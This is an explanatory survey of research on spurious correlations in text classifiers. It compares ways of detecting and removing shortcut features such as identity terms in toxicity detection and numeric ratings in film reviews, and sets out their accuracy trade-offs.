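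### Finding suspect words in neural classifiers

Both methods start from a model with easily inspected coefficients, and the deletion experiment also needed people to label words. Later researchers tried to find suspect words automatically in neural classifiers. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), Wang, Sridhar and colleagues started with words that received strong attention in BERT. They kept those that mattered in one dataset but not in another, since "good" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. They then replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept it as a suspect if accuracy changed.

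Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined how a neutral word gains influence in a classifier. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on Amazon reviews filtered so that those containing "movie" were always negative and those containing "book" were always positive. Before and after training, they listed the words whose internal representations were most similar to that of "movie". At first these included "film", "music" and "picture". After training they included "disappointing" and "flawed", so the model now represented "movie" much like a negative word.

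To measure this drift, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score:

(1/K) · Σ |f*(nᵢ before) − f*(nᵢ after)|

Here nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour, K is 100, and f* is the probability that a reference model trained on unfiltered data assigns to one fixed label. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "Film", which the filtering had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

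The same drift occurred without any filtering. In a standard set of film-review sentences, 92 percent of the training examples with "spielberg" were positive. The neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar-looking names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg", to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

The score, however, was only moderately precise at detecting spurious words. Human annotators judged 53 percent of its top 50 words to be spurious for film reviews and 43 percent for toxic comments. For film reviews, the figure for Wang and colleagues' method was 32 percent. Deleting the whole list would therefore also remove many genuine words.

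Chew and colleagues kept the words and used methods that limit how far training can move the language model from its original state, in which "movie" still resembles "film". The table compares accuracy on filtered test data, where the artificial correlation holds, with accuracy on unfiltered texts that contain at least one of the chosen words. For the comments, they chose the word "people" and made it correlate with toxicity.

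| Training | Amazon, filtered | Amazon, unfiltered with word | Comments, filtered | Comments, unfiltered with word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on changes to its parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Standard, on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

With the penalty, the drop on filtered data was 0.4 points for Amazon reviews and 1.7 for comments, against gains of 38.0 and 30.6 points. This trade-off is far better than in the deletion experiment, but the setting was also more favourable. Models trained on unfiltered Amazon reviews were right about 95 percent of the time, so the rest of the text usually made the sentiment clear without "movie" or "book". The filtered test sets also include texts with none of the chosen words, which reduces the measured drop. Freezing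 the language model altogether caused a much larger drop, because it also prevented the model from adapting to the task.

Results are more modest for naturally occurring correlations. Wang and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with suspect words hidden, after people had confirmed that the words were spurious, and tested them on a different kind of review. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. They also trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender predicted the occupation. Hiding the suspect words only during training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5 to 92.4 percent. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

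Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, penalised RoBERTa during training for relying heavily on the quarter of words in each text that most influenced its output. This rule needs no labelled words, but it can also flag words that do indicate sentiment. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, stayed above 0.91 on the kinds of review used in training. It was about 0.24 lower on tweets, which were not in the training data. When they chose the words at random, the drop was 0.26, but the gap between the two drops was about as large as the variation between training runs.

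Classifiers may not rely on some of the words suspected of misleading them. *UNMASK* tested 13 word features strongly correlated with sentiment in two film-review datasets. Editing them out did not significantly change BERT's predictions for any of the 13, and debiasing against such features on one dataset only lowered accuracy from 92.1 to 91.9 percent.

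## Deleting identity terms from a toxicity classifier

Toxicity classifiers often rely on words that name social groups. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About a tenth of their test comments were toxic, so these figures imply that somewhat more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

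### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues left the identity terms in place and changed the training data. To the 127,820 training comments, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the share of toxic texts to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the Wikipedia passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5 percent were.

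The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.959. On artificial sentences made by inserting many different identity terms into templates, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people", it rose from 0.952 to 0.960. The differences between the terms' false-positive rates shrank by 29 percent in total, and the differences between their false-negative rates shrank by 16 percent. Adding the same number of random passages did not produce similar improvements.

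The tests showed no apparent loss of performance from debiasing, but neither was well suited to detecting one. Few ordinary comments contain an identity term, so large changes in the scores of those that do hardly affect the overall AUC. The toxic artificial sentences contain words such as "hate" and "gross", so a classifier can recognise them as toxic without the identity term.

### Replacing the terms with a placeholder

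A more drastic remedy is to hide the terms from the classifier. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) replaced every identity term on a list with the same placeholder, a method they call blindness. Their standard classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. With the placeholder, both scored 0.61. The classifier had learned to associate the placeholder with toxicity, so the sentence about straight people now scored as toxic too.

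Khani and Liang measured how this kind of replacement affects each group. From a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, they selected about 11,000 that contained at least one of 17 identity terms. Each term occurred at least 30 times in toxic comments and 30 times in non-toxic ones. Since every selected comment contained a term, the placeholder appeared in all of them and could provide little information about toxicity.

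The experiment used only 500 labelled comments for training and was repeated 50 times. The classifier was a logistic regression on tf-idf values, which give a word more weight if it is frequent in a comment and less if it is common across all comments. One version was given comments with the identity terms left in, and the other was given comments with the placeholder instead.

| | With identity terms | With placeholder |
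|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Largest gap between terms, toxic comments | 70.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Largest gap between terms, non-toxic comments | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |

The robust accuracy shows how heavily the first version relied on identity terms. For about 15 percent of comments, it classified the original text correctly but would have been wrong if the comment had named some other group.

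The largest changes were for comments containing "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones. These changes are almost as large as the reductions in the two gaps, which suggests that the gaps narrowed in opposite ways. On non-toxic comments, accuracy for "gay" probably rose towards that of the other terms. On toxic comments, it probably started highest and fell towards the rest, so most of the reduction in that gap would have come from the classifier catching less abuse.

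### Who gains and who loses

If a site removes comments that the classifier labels toxic, the change would lead it to wrongly remove 19 fewer of every 100 harmless comments about being gay. But the site would also leave up 40 more of every 100 toxic comments containing the word "gay". Many of these probably target gay people, so someone whose harmless comments are no longer removed may also see more abuse.

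The placeholder raises accuracy on comments containing "gay" only if more than about 68 percent of them are harmless. This break-even share is 40/(40 + 19), where 40 is the percentage-point rise in the miss rate and 19 is the fall in the false-alarm rate. In Dixon and colleagues' data, roughly 42 percent of these comments were harmless, so the placeholder would produce about 80 fewer false alarms and 232 more missed toxic comments per 1,000. On a forum where 95 percent were harmless, it would produce about 180 fewer false alarms and 20 more misses. A site that considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm would need a break-even share above 68 percent.

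Garg and colleagues observed the same trade-off with a neural network trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on another forum. When they used methods that made predictions less dependent on identity terms, the network correctly classified more of the non-toxic comments containing those terms but fewer of the toxic ones. With the placeholder, the average gap between terms fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points on non-toxic comments but rose from 8.2 to 11.4 points on toxic ones. Khani and Liang found that the gap on toxic comments shrank, but they used different data and compared only the two terms that were furthest apart.

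The trade-off also appears when developers keep identity terms but change how much weight each group gets in training. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small version of BERT on CivilComments with more weight on rare groups. For comments that mention white people, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884, which suggests fewer false alarms, but the BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830, which suggests more missed toxicity. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

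Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false alarms and missed abuse both happen because classifiers rely on vocabulary instead of on what a message does. If so, making a classifier less sensitive to certain words will reduce false alarms but increase missed abuse, unless it also gets better at recognising abuse.

Large language models may have partly achieved this. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each sentence named. Differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared when the rest of the sentence was the same. But two models still missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of the two treated "I really can't stand women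 like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

### Why removal can raise error even when the feature adds nothing

The placeholder may have lowered accuracy by hiding useful information, but Khani and Liang's theory covers the case where no useful information is lost. A small linear regression shows how the error can still rise in that case.

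Suppose the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are legitimate features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + a·z₂, where a is a fixed number. The training data contain a single example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Because z₂ is zero, a model can't learn its true weight from this example.

Many combinations of weights fit one example. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the combination with the smallest sum of squares, as standard training procedures tend to do in models of this kind. The two models then learn different weights:

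1. Without s, the model needs a weight of 2 on z₁ to produce the right output. It gives z₂ a weight of 0, so its weights are [2, 0] and their squares add up to 4.
2. With s, the model can split the work by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. This also produces 2, but the squares add up to only 2, so training prefers it.
3. The second model's prediction is z₁ + s. Substituting z₁ + a·z₂ for s turns this into 2z₁ + a·z₂, so the model has implicitly learned the weights [2, a].

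The true weight of z₂ is 2. The model without s estimates it as 0, and the model with s estimates it as a, so removing s raises the error when a is between 0 and 4. For a test example z = [1, 1], the right answer is 4, and the model without s predicts 2. The model with s predicts 3.5 if a is 1.5, so removing s hurts, but it predicts 1 if a is −1, in which case removing s helps.

In a toxicity classifier, z₂ might stand for an insult that does not occur in the 500 labelled comments. If the insult often accompanies "gay", a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity will catch some comments containing the insult. But it will also wrongly flag comments if a harmless word that is missing from the labelled comments, such as "wedding", often accompanies "gay".

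Removing one feature can therefore help some groups and hurt others. Khani and Liang show this by adding a third feature. The true weights are now [2, 2, 2], the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example is [1, 0, 0]. The model with s implicitly learns [2, 2, −2], while the model without it learns [2, 0, 0]. Removing s raises the error on texts that differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it on texts that differ mainly in z₃.

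In general, keeping the feature lowers the error if two conditions hold. The feature's relation to the label must have the same sign in the directions that training did not cover as in those it did, and the model's weight on the feature must be less than twice the weight that would minimise the error on the test texts. Both conditions depend on which legitimate features vary in those texts, so the correlation between the feature and the label is not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

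### Why balanced data are no guarantee

Balancing the data, as Dixon and colleagues did, therefore does not determine whether removal would help. Khani and Liang illustrate this with four legitimate features, true weights [1, 0, 1, 0] and a spurious feature s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0], with a correct output of 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with a correct output of 0. Both have s = 1, so s is unrelated to the output. The model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this lets it use smaller weights elsewhere.

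| Test example | s | Correct output | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [−1, −1, 1, −4] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first two test examples come from Khani and Liang, and the last two apply the same weights to other inputs. Each pair has the same values of s and the same correct outputs as the training data. Removing s lowers the error on the first pair and raises it on the second.

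The effect of removing a term was similarly unpredictable in the comments. Removal had little effect on accuracy for some terms, such as "straight" and "young", and a large effect for others, such as "male" and "Chinese". The ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments containing a term did not explain the difference.

More training data should reduce this kind of loss, because it leaves fewer features unseen. In Khani and Liang's experiment with pairs of digits, the two models became more alike as the number of labelled examples grew. Some of the 1.1-point loss on comments may therefore be due to the small training set. Garg and colleagues used far more comments and found almost the same AUC with and without the placeholder, between 0.962 and 0.964. However, their test set also included comments without identity terms, which would hide much of any loss.

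### Self-training on unlabelled comments

Khani and Liang tried to recover the lost accuracy with robust self-training, which uses texts that nobody has labelled:

1. Train a classifier with the feature on the labelled texts.
2. Use this classifier to label a large number of unlabelled texts.
3. Train a second classifier, without the feature, on both sets of texts.

Suppose the two-feature example has one unlabelled input, z = [0, 1], with s = a. The first model predicts a, so the second model learns a weight of a for z₂. The second model ends up with the weights [2, a] and doesn't use s, so editing s doesn't affect its predictions. Khani and Liang proved that, with enough unlabelled data, the second linear model always makes the same predictions as the first.

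The method comes from research on making classifiers robust to small changes in their inputs, which often adds altered copies of the training examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can raise the error on ordinary inputs even when every added label is correct. Suppose the true weights of two features are 4 and 0, and a model trained on examples with neither feature gives both a weight of 0. An added example containing both features shows only that their weights sum to 4, so the model gives each a weight of 2. This makes its weight for the second feature, which had been correct, wrong. If that feature varies much more than the first in the test data, the error rises. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training avoids this increase in linear regression without noise.

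On the toxic comments, self-training raised the accuracy of the classifier without identity terms from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, recovering about half of the drop from 90.1. On the digit pairs, it recovered the whole overall loss, but accuracy on mismatched pairs fell from 64.1 to 56.7 percent, close to the 53.4 percent of the classifier that used the feature. This is a serious drawback for moderation, because the second classifier learns to repeat the first one's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the first flags harmless comments because they contain "gay", the second may learn to flag the words that usually accompany it.

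Khani and Liang give two reasons for the small gain on comments. One is that some comments are toxic only because of the particular term, which no amount of unlabelled text can replace. Garg and colleagues give the example "That's so gay", which uses the word as an insult, whereas "That's so straight" does not. They also examined 83 toxic comments that their standard classifier caught but a debiased one missed. The debiased classifier was trained with a penalty for changing its score when one identity term replaced another. One author judged that 27 of the 83 comments depended on the specific term, which supports the explanation but leaves about two thirds of them unexplained.

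The other reason is biased labels. Raters labelled "username is gay" as toxic, which Khani and Liang consider a mistake, although on a discussion page the comment may have been meant as an insult. If a label is wrong because of the identity term, a classifier that ignores the term loses measured accuracy when it classifies the text correctly. *ModelCitizens* (2025) provides evidence that such bias is common. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, raters from outside the group gave higher toxicity ratings than raters who belonged to it.

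Correcting the labels may work better than debiasing the classifier. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, 2020) tested this on tweets in African American English, which classifiers flag as toxic too often. Zhou used a language model to translate these tweets into English more typical of white Americans, and changed a toxic label to non-toxic if a classifier classified the translation as non-toxic. Training on the new labels reduced bias against the dialect more than any of the debiasing methods did, even though the corrections were imperfect.

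### Shifting reliance to other features

Removing one spurious feature can make a classifier rely more on another. Khani and Liang show this with two spurious features, s₁ and s₂, and a single training example in which z₁, s₁ and s₂ all equal 1 and the correct output is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each of the three. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ both rise to 1, which increases any error that s₁ causes on other texts.

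They observed a small effect of this kind in their lipstick classifier, to which they had added hair colour as a second spurious feature alongside earrings. When they removed hair colour, robust accuracy with respect to earrings fell from 68.5 to 66.7 percent, and accuracy on the worst group, people with earrings but no lipstick, fell from 37.0 to 33.3 percent. Two later works, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) and *MiMu* (2025), cite further research in which reducing a model's dependence on one spurious feature increased its dependence on others.

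Zhou found signs of the same problem in toxicity detection. In a set of tweets, a standard classifier wrongly flagged 64.7 percent of non-toxic tweets containing swear words. Training it to rely less on swear words cut this to 43.7 percent, but false alarms on neutral mentions of minority groups rose from 10.2 to 14.0 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent. When the training targeted swear words, slurs and identity terms together, false alarms on swearing fell almost as far, to 44.6 percent. False alarms on neutral mentions were 11.2 percent, and the difference from the standard classifier was within the variation between runs. Targeting several related features at once may therefore limit how much errors shift from one feature to another.

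Hiding identity terms does not always make a classifier rely more on other words. Garg and colleagues replaced 35 identity terms with the placeholder and then swapped terms that were not on the list. These swaps changed the toxicity score by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.091 for the standard classifier, so hiding the listed terms barely changed the influence of the others.

Deleting listed terms misses words that no list includes. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collects harmless examples of queer slang and tests two existing classifiers on them. One, trained on Wikipedia comments, flagged 7.8 percent of the examples as toxic, and the other flagged 31.2 percent. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some expressions without slurs, such as "throw shade", scored equally high.

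## Numeric ratings in film reviews: seven methods compared

A rating such as "8/10" is the reviewer's own verdict, so a classifier that ignores it loses real evidence, whereas an identity term is rarely a good reason to call a comment toxic. Bansal and Sharma compared seven ways of reducing a classifier's reliance on such ratings, using them as baselines for their own method, which keeps a feature's estimated effect instead of removing it.

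### The reviews and their ratings

Bansal and Sharma selected IMDB film reviews containing either a high rating ("7/", "8/" or "9/") or a low one ("2/", "3/" or "4/"). They replaced high ratings with the token "Treated", deleted low ratings, and kept equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The token predicts the sentiment with 90 percent accuracy. Since every review originally had one of these ratings, the absence of the token is a strong sign of a negative review.

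The paper's appendix describes a slightly different format, with "Treated" or "Untreated" at the start of each review. The information is the same, but the position could matter because the classifiers use only the first 256 words or word pieces, and many reviewers put their rating at the end.

The matching is also crude. A review that awards "4/5" or "3/4" would count as having a low rating, and one that mentions "9/11" would count as having a high one. Some exceptions to the correlation may therefore come from how the data were prepared rather than from reviewers whose rating and verdict disagree.

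Whether the rating is spurious depends on the task. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) treats it as an artifact because it takes the task to be inferring sentiment from text that does not state it outright. In its experiment with a classifier trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews, removing the rating from 100 test reviews changed 9 percent of the predictions. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed 34 percent, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative ones a 10 changed 38 percent, so a false rating often overrode the text.

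### Gains and losses in each group

Bansal and Sharma trained BERT on only 1,354 reviews and averaged the results of three runs. They compared standard training with these methods:

- Deletion takes the token out of every review.
- Subsampling drops training reviews until the token is no longer correlated with the label.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- Product of experts trains the classifier alongside a weak model that has learned the shortcut.
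- Debiased focal loss uses such a weak model to reduce the weight of reviews that fit the shortcut.
- A variant of debiased focal loss works without feature labels.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases the token from the trained classifier's internal representation.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle groups are the minority groups.

| Method | Negative, no token | Negative, token | Positive, no token | Positive, token | Overall | Average-group |
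|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.53 | 5.82 | 20.78 | 99.87 | 88.98 | 56.25 |
| Deletion | 81.96 | 79.37 | 69.26 | 76.73 | 78.71 | 76.83 |
| Subsampling | 71.53 | 65.08 | 74.46 | 85.67 | 77.51 | 74.18 |
| Group DRO | 79.40 | 55.56 | 67.97 | 90.66 | 82.25 | 73.40 |
| Product of experts | 98.59 | 14.29 | 24.68 | 98.82 | 89.27 | 59.09 |
| Debiased focal loss | 96.87 | 8.99 | 30.30 | 99.28 | 88.78 | 58.86 |
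| Focal loss without feature labels | 94.82 | 7.41 | 41.56 | 99.67 | 88.70 | 60.86 |
| INLP | 68.33 | 58.73 | 49.78 | 50.43 | 58.82 | 56.82 |

Bansal and Sharma do not report how many test reviews each group contains, so the counts below are inferred from the accuracies. Group sizes of 521, 63, 77 and 507, in column order, reproduce the overall accuracy of every method and give 584 reviews for each label, as expected from a balanced test set. However, they add up to 1,168, while the paper's appendix gives a test set of 1,328 reviews. The reason for the difference is unclear.

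The next table shows how many more or fewer reviews each method classifies correctly than standard training. It includes a second set of experiments with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The same group sizes reproduce the overall accuracies in those experiments too.

| Method | BERT, minority (140) | BERT, majority (1,028) | DistilBERT, minority (140) | DistilBERT, majority (1,028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
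| Deletion | +84 | −204 | +62 | −224 |
| Subsampling | +79 | −213 | +60 | −240 |
| Group DRO | +68 | −146 | +62 | −215 |
| Product of experts | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| Debiased focal loss | +9 | −12 | −13 | +9 |
| Focal loss without feature labels | +17 | −20 | +12 | −10 |
| INLP | +56 | −408 | +31 | −476 |

The results follow the same three patterns with BERT and DistilBERT. Deletion, subsampling and Group DRO increase the number of minority reviews classified correctly, but reduce the number of correct majority reviews by more. Product of experts and both versions of debiased focal loss have little effect. INLP causes so many errors on majority reviews that average-group accuracy is roughly unchanged with BERT and falls by 11 points with DistilBERT.

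With BERT, the break-even share is about 25 percent for deletion, 27 percent for subsampling and 23 percent for Group DRO. With DistilBERT, all three are between 32 and 36 percent. Minority reviews make up only 12 percent of the inferred test set.

The standard classifier had learned little besides the token. A rule that labels reviews positive if they contain the token and negative otherwise would be right on 1,028 of the 1,168 reviews, or 88.0 percent. The standard classifier was right on about 11 more. Without the token, BERT was right on only 78.7 percent. If the aim is overall accuracy, a classifier this inaccurate on the text alone should follow the rating unless the text is unusually clear, even though it will then misclassify most of the minority reviews.

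### Deletion, subsampling and Group DRO

Deletion removes the token from both training and test reviews, yet the classifier was 7 points more accurate on positive reviews that originally had the token than on those that did not. The remaining text must therefore differ between the groups, perhaps because reviewers who give a film 8 out of 10 also praise it more clearly. Removing a feature perfectly does not necessarily make a classifier equally accurate in every group.

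Deletion probably lowered accuracy more than it would have with a larger training set. In the *UNMASK* experiments, BERT reached 92.1 percent accuracy on another set of film reviews. If a classifier did as well on the reviews used here without the token, it would beat the standard classifier's 89.0 percent, and deletion would not lower overall accuracy.

Bansal and Sharma subsampled the reviews to break the correlation while keeping the overall shares of positive reviews and of reviews with the token unchanged. To match the proportions of the inferred test set, the training set could keep only about 300 of its 1,354 reviews. The resulting classifier was nearly as accurate as the one trained on all the reviews without the token, which suggests that losing the data did limited damage.

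An alternative is to keep every review and give the rare ones more weight, but a large model can memorise them whatever their weight. In the 2020 study of model size by Sagawa and colleagues, the smallest network trained this way on the hair-colour photographs had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent, while the largest networks exceeded 60 percent.

Subsampling avoids the problem by making exceptions as common as typical examples, so a model that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorise about half the data. In the same study, a large model trained on less than 5 percent of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

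Group DRO also needs to know each training example's group. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y) | group g]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of reviews. Bansal and Sharma drew equally from all four groups.
2. Compute the average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
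4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the weighted loss.

Bansal and Sharma used a step size of 0.01, so a group whose loss is higher by 1 gains about 1 percent in relative weight at each step. Over many steps, the weight shifts toward whichever group has the highest loss.

This method can also fail when the classifier memorises its training data. Once the classifier fits every training example, no group has a high loss for the weights to correct. In their 2019 work on group shifts, Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. For BERT on sentence pairs, stopping training early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 percent and lowered its average accuracy only from 82.0 to 81.4 percent. A stronger penalty on large parameters did not help BERT. Bansal and Sharma likewise found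 that increasing this penalty tenfold made their results worse.

On the film reviews, Group DRO got 2.2 more majority reviews wrong for each additional minority review it got right, compared with 2.4 for deletion and 2.7 for subsampling. Group DRO is designed to improve accuracy on the worst group, but its worst-group accuracy was only 55.6 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for deletion. The training set may have contained only about 70 negative reviews with the token, too few for the classifier to learn much about such reviews in general.

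With larger datasets, raising worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy far less. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeats results for a dataset of sentence pairs from Yang and colleagues' earlier comparison. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8 to 76.0 percent, while average accuracy barely changed, from 80.9 to 81.1 percent. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy to 72.3 percent but lowered average accuracy to 77.2 percent. The version of this dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used has 206,175 training pairs, with 1,521 in the smallest group.

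*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO's effect on majority accuracy also varied with the data in an experiment on artificial images. In one version of a dataset, the method corrected about half of the minority examples but lowered majority accuracy. In another, it corrected many minority examples while majority accuracy stayed high. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises earlier findings that simple methods such as subsampling and reweighting compete well with more elaborate ones on common benchmarks.

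### Product of experts and debiased focal loss

These methods use a weak model's predictions to identify reviews whose labels the shortcut already predicts, without changing the mix of reviews. Bansal and Sharma used TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, as the weak model. After training, only the main classifier is needed.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, describe how both methods work. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1:

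combined(y) = weak(y) · main(y) / Σ weak(k) · main(k)

where the sum runs over all labels k. Training then adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction correct.

Suppose the weak model gives a 90 percent probability to the label that the token suggests, while the main model is undecided. The combined prediction then gives the right label a probability of 90 percent on a typical review but only 10 percent on an exception. Training pushes the main model's score toward the right label with a strength of 1 minus this probability, which is 0.1 for a typical review and 0.9 for an exception. If there are nine typical reviews for every exception, the pushes cancel out, so the main model gains nothing by using the token and has to rely on other clues.

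Bansal and Sharma's version added the main model's ordinary loss at full weight, so using the token again lowered the training loss. If the main model could use only the token, with the same 90 percent correlation, standard training would make it 90 percent confident in the label the token suggests, and product of experts alone would leave it at 50 percent. Minimising the sum of the two losses would make it about 82 percent confident, so it would still follow the token whenever the text was unclear. This may largely explain why the method had only a small effect on the film reviews.

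Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, measured the effect of adding the ordinary loss. They trained BERT on sentence pairs and tested it on ordinary pairs and on pairs whose many shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other.

| Training | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with misleading overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 56.4% |
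| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 41.4% |

Adding the ordinary loss recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on ordinary pairs but lost about half of the gain on misleading ones. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues added an artificial clue to the training data and found that product of experts also became less effective as exceptions to the clue became very rare. The main model learns from the weak model's mistakes, and the weak model makes few mistakes when the clue is almost always right. The film review training data probably contained about 160 exceptions.

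Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's ordinary loss on each review by a weight:

(1 − weak(y))^γ

Here y is the correct label, and γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the weak model gives y a higher probability. With γ = 2, the value that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used, a typical review in the example above gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and an exception gets 0.9² = 0.81, so each exception counts as much as 81 typical reviews. Even with nine typical reviews for every exception, the exceptions would dominate training and could teach the classifier to treat the token as a sign of the opposite label.

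The method had only a small effect on the film reviews, although it greatly reduced overall accuracy on one of Bansal and Sharma's toxicity datasets. The small effect has no obvious explanation, since they report that the weak model did learn the shortcut. It may be partly due to how they selected models, because they kept the version of each classifier that did best on validation data. If they judged this by overall accuracy, they would have favoured versions that relied on the token.

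The weak model may also have learned real signs of sentiment along with the token, because TinyBERT was given the whole review. Both methods would then make the main model rely less on those signs too. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT to check claims against evidence, they gave their weak model only the claim. On a test set where the claim alone gave no clue to the answer, product of experts raised accuracy from 56.5 to 66.3 percent, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0 percent. On ordinary data, product of experts did not lower accuracy, while debiased focal loss lowered it by 2.9 points. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also found that product of experts worked best on the tasks it examined.

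In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) present the variant without feature labels, which replaces the weak model with a success detector. The detector takes the main model's internal representation of a text and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. It is not given the task. Orgad and Belinkov reason that if the detector can still predict success or failure, the main model is probably relying on something simple, so they give the text less weight.

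In Bansal and Sharma's experiments, the detector failed to learn this and gave the same prediction for every text. The method still differs from standard training in this case, because it gives more weight to reviews that the main model currently gets wrong, many of which are minority reviews. For example, if the detector always predicts a 90 percent chance of success and γ = 2, reviews that the main model gets right have a weight of 0.01 and those it gets wrong have a weight of 0.81. This extra weight could be why accuracy on positive reviews without the token doubled from 20.8 to 41.6 percent.

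Orgad and Belinkov found that debiasing was less effective without dialect labels. They classified the sentiment of tweets in African American English and mainstream US English. With BERT, the typical gap in true-positive rates between the dialects fell from 26.7 to 24.0 points using a method without dialect labels, and to 12.4 points using a related method with them. Both methods lowered accuracy by just under 2 points.

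The film-review results are too imprecise to rank the three methods that changed little. Product of experts, for example, raised accuracy on negative reviews with the token from 5.8 to 14.3 percent, but the gain was only about five reviews, and the standard error across runs was 8.5 points.

### Why INLP lost so much

INLP works on a classifier that has already been through standard training. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed these steps:

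1. Use the classifier to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the unwanted feature from the vectors.
3. Remove from every vector the part that the probe used. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each vector z becomes z − (z · u)u.
4. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the more common feature value.
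5. Retrain the last layer to predict the label from what remains.

When a feature has two values, each round removes one dimension. Bansal and Sharma allowed up to 100 rounds, which would remove at most 100 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors.

The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85.0 percent accuracy.

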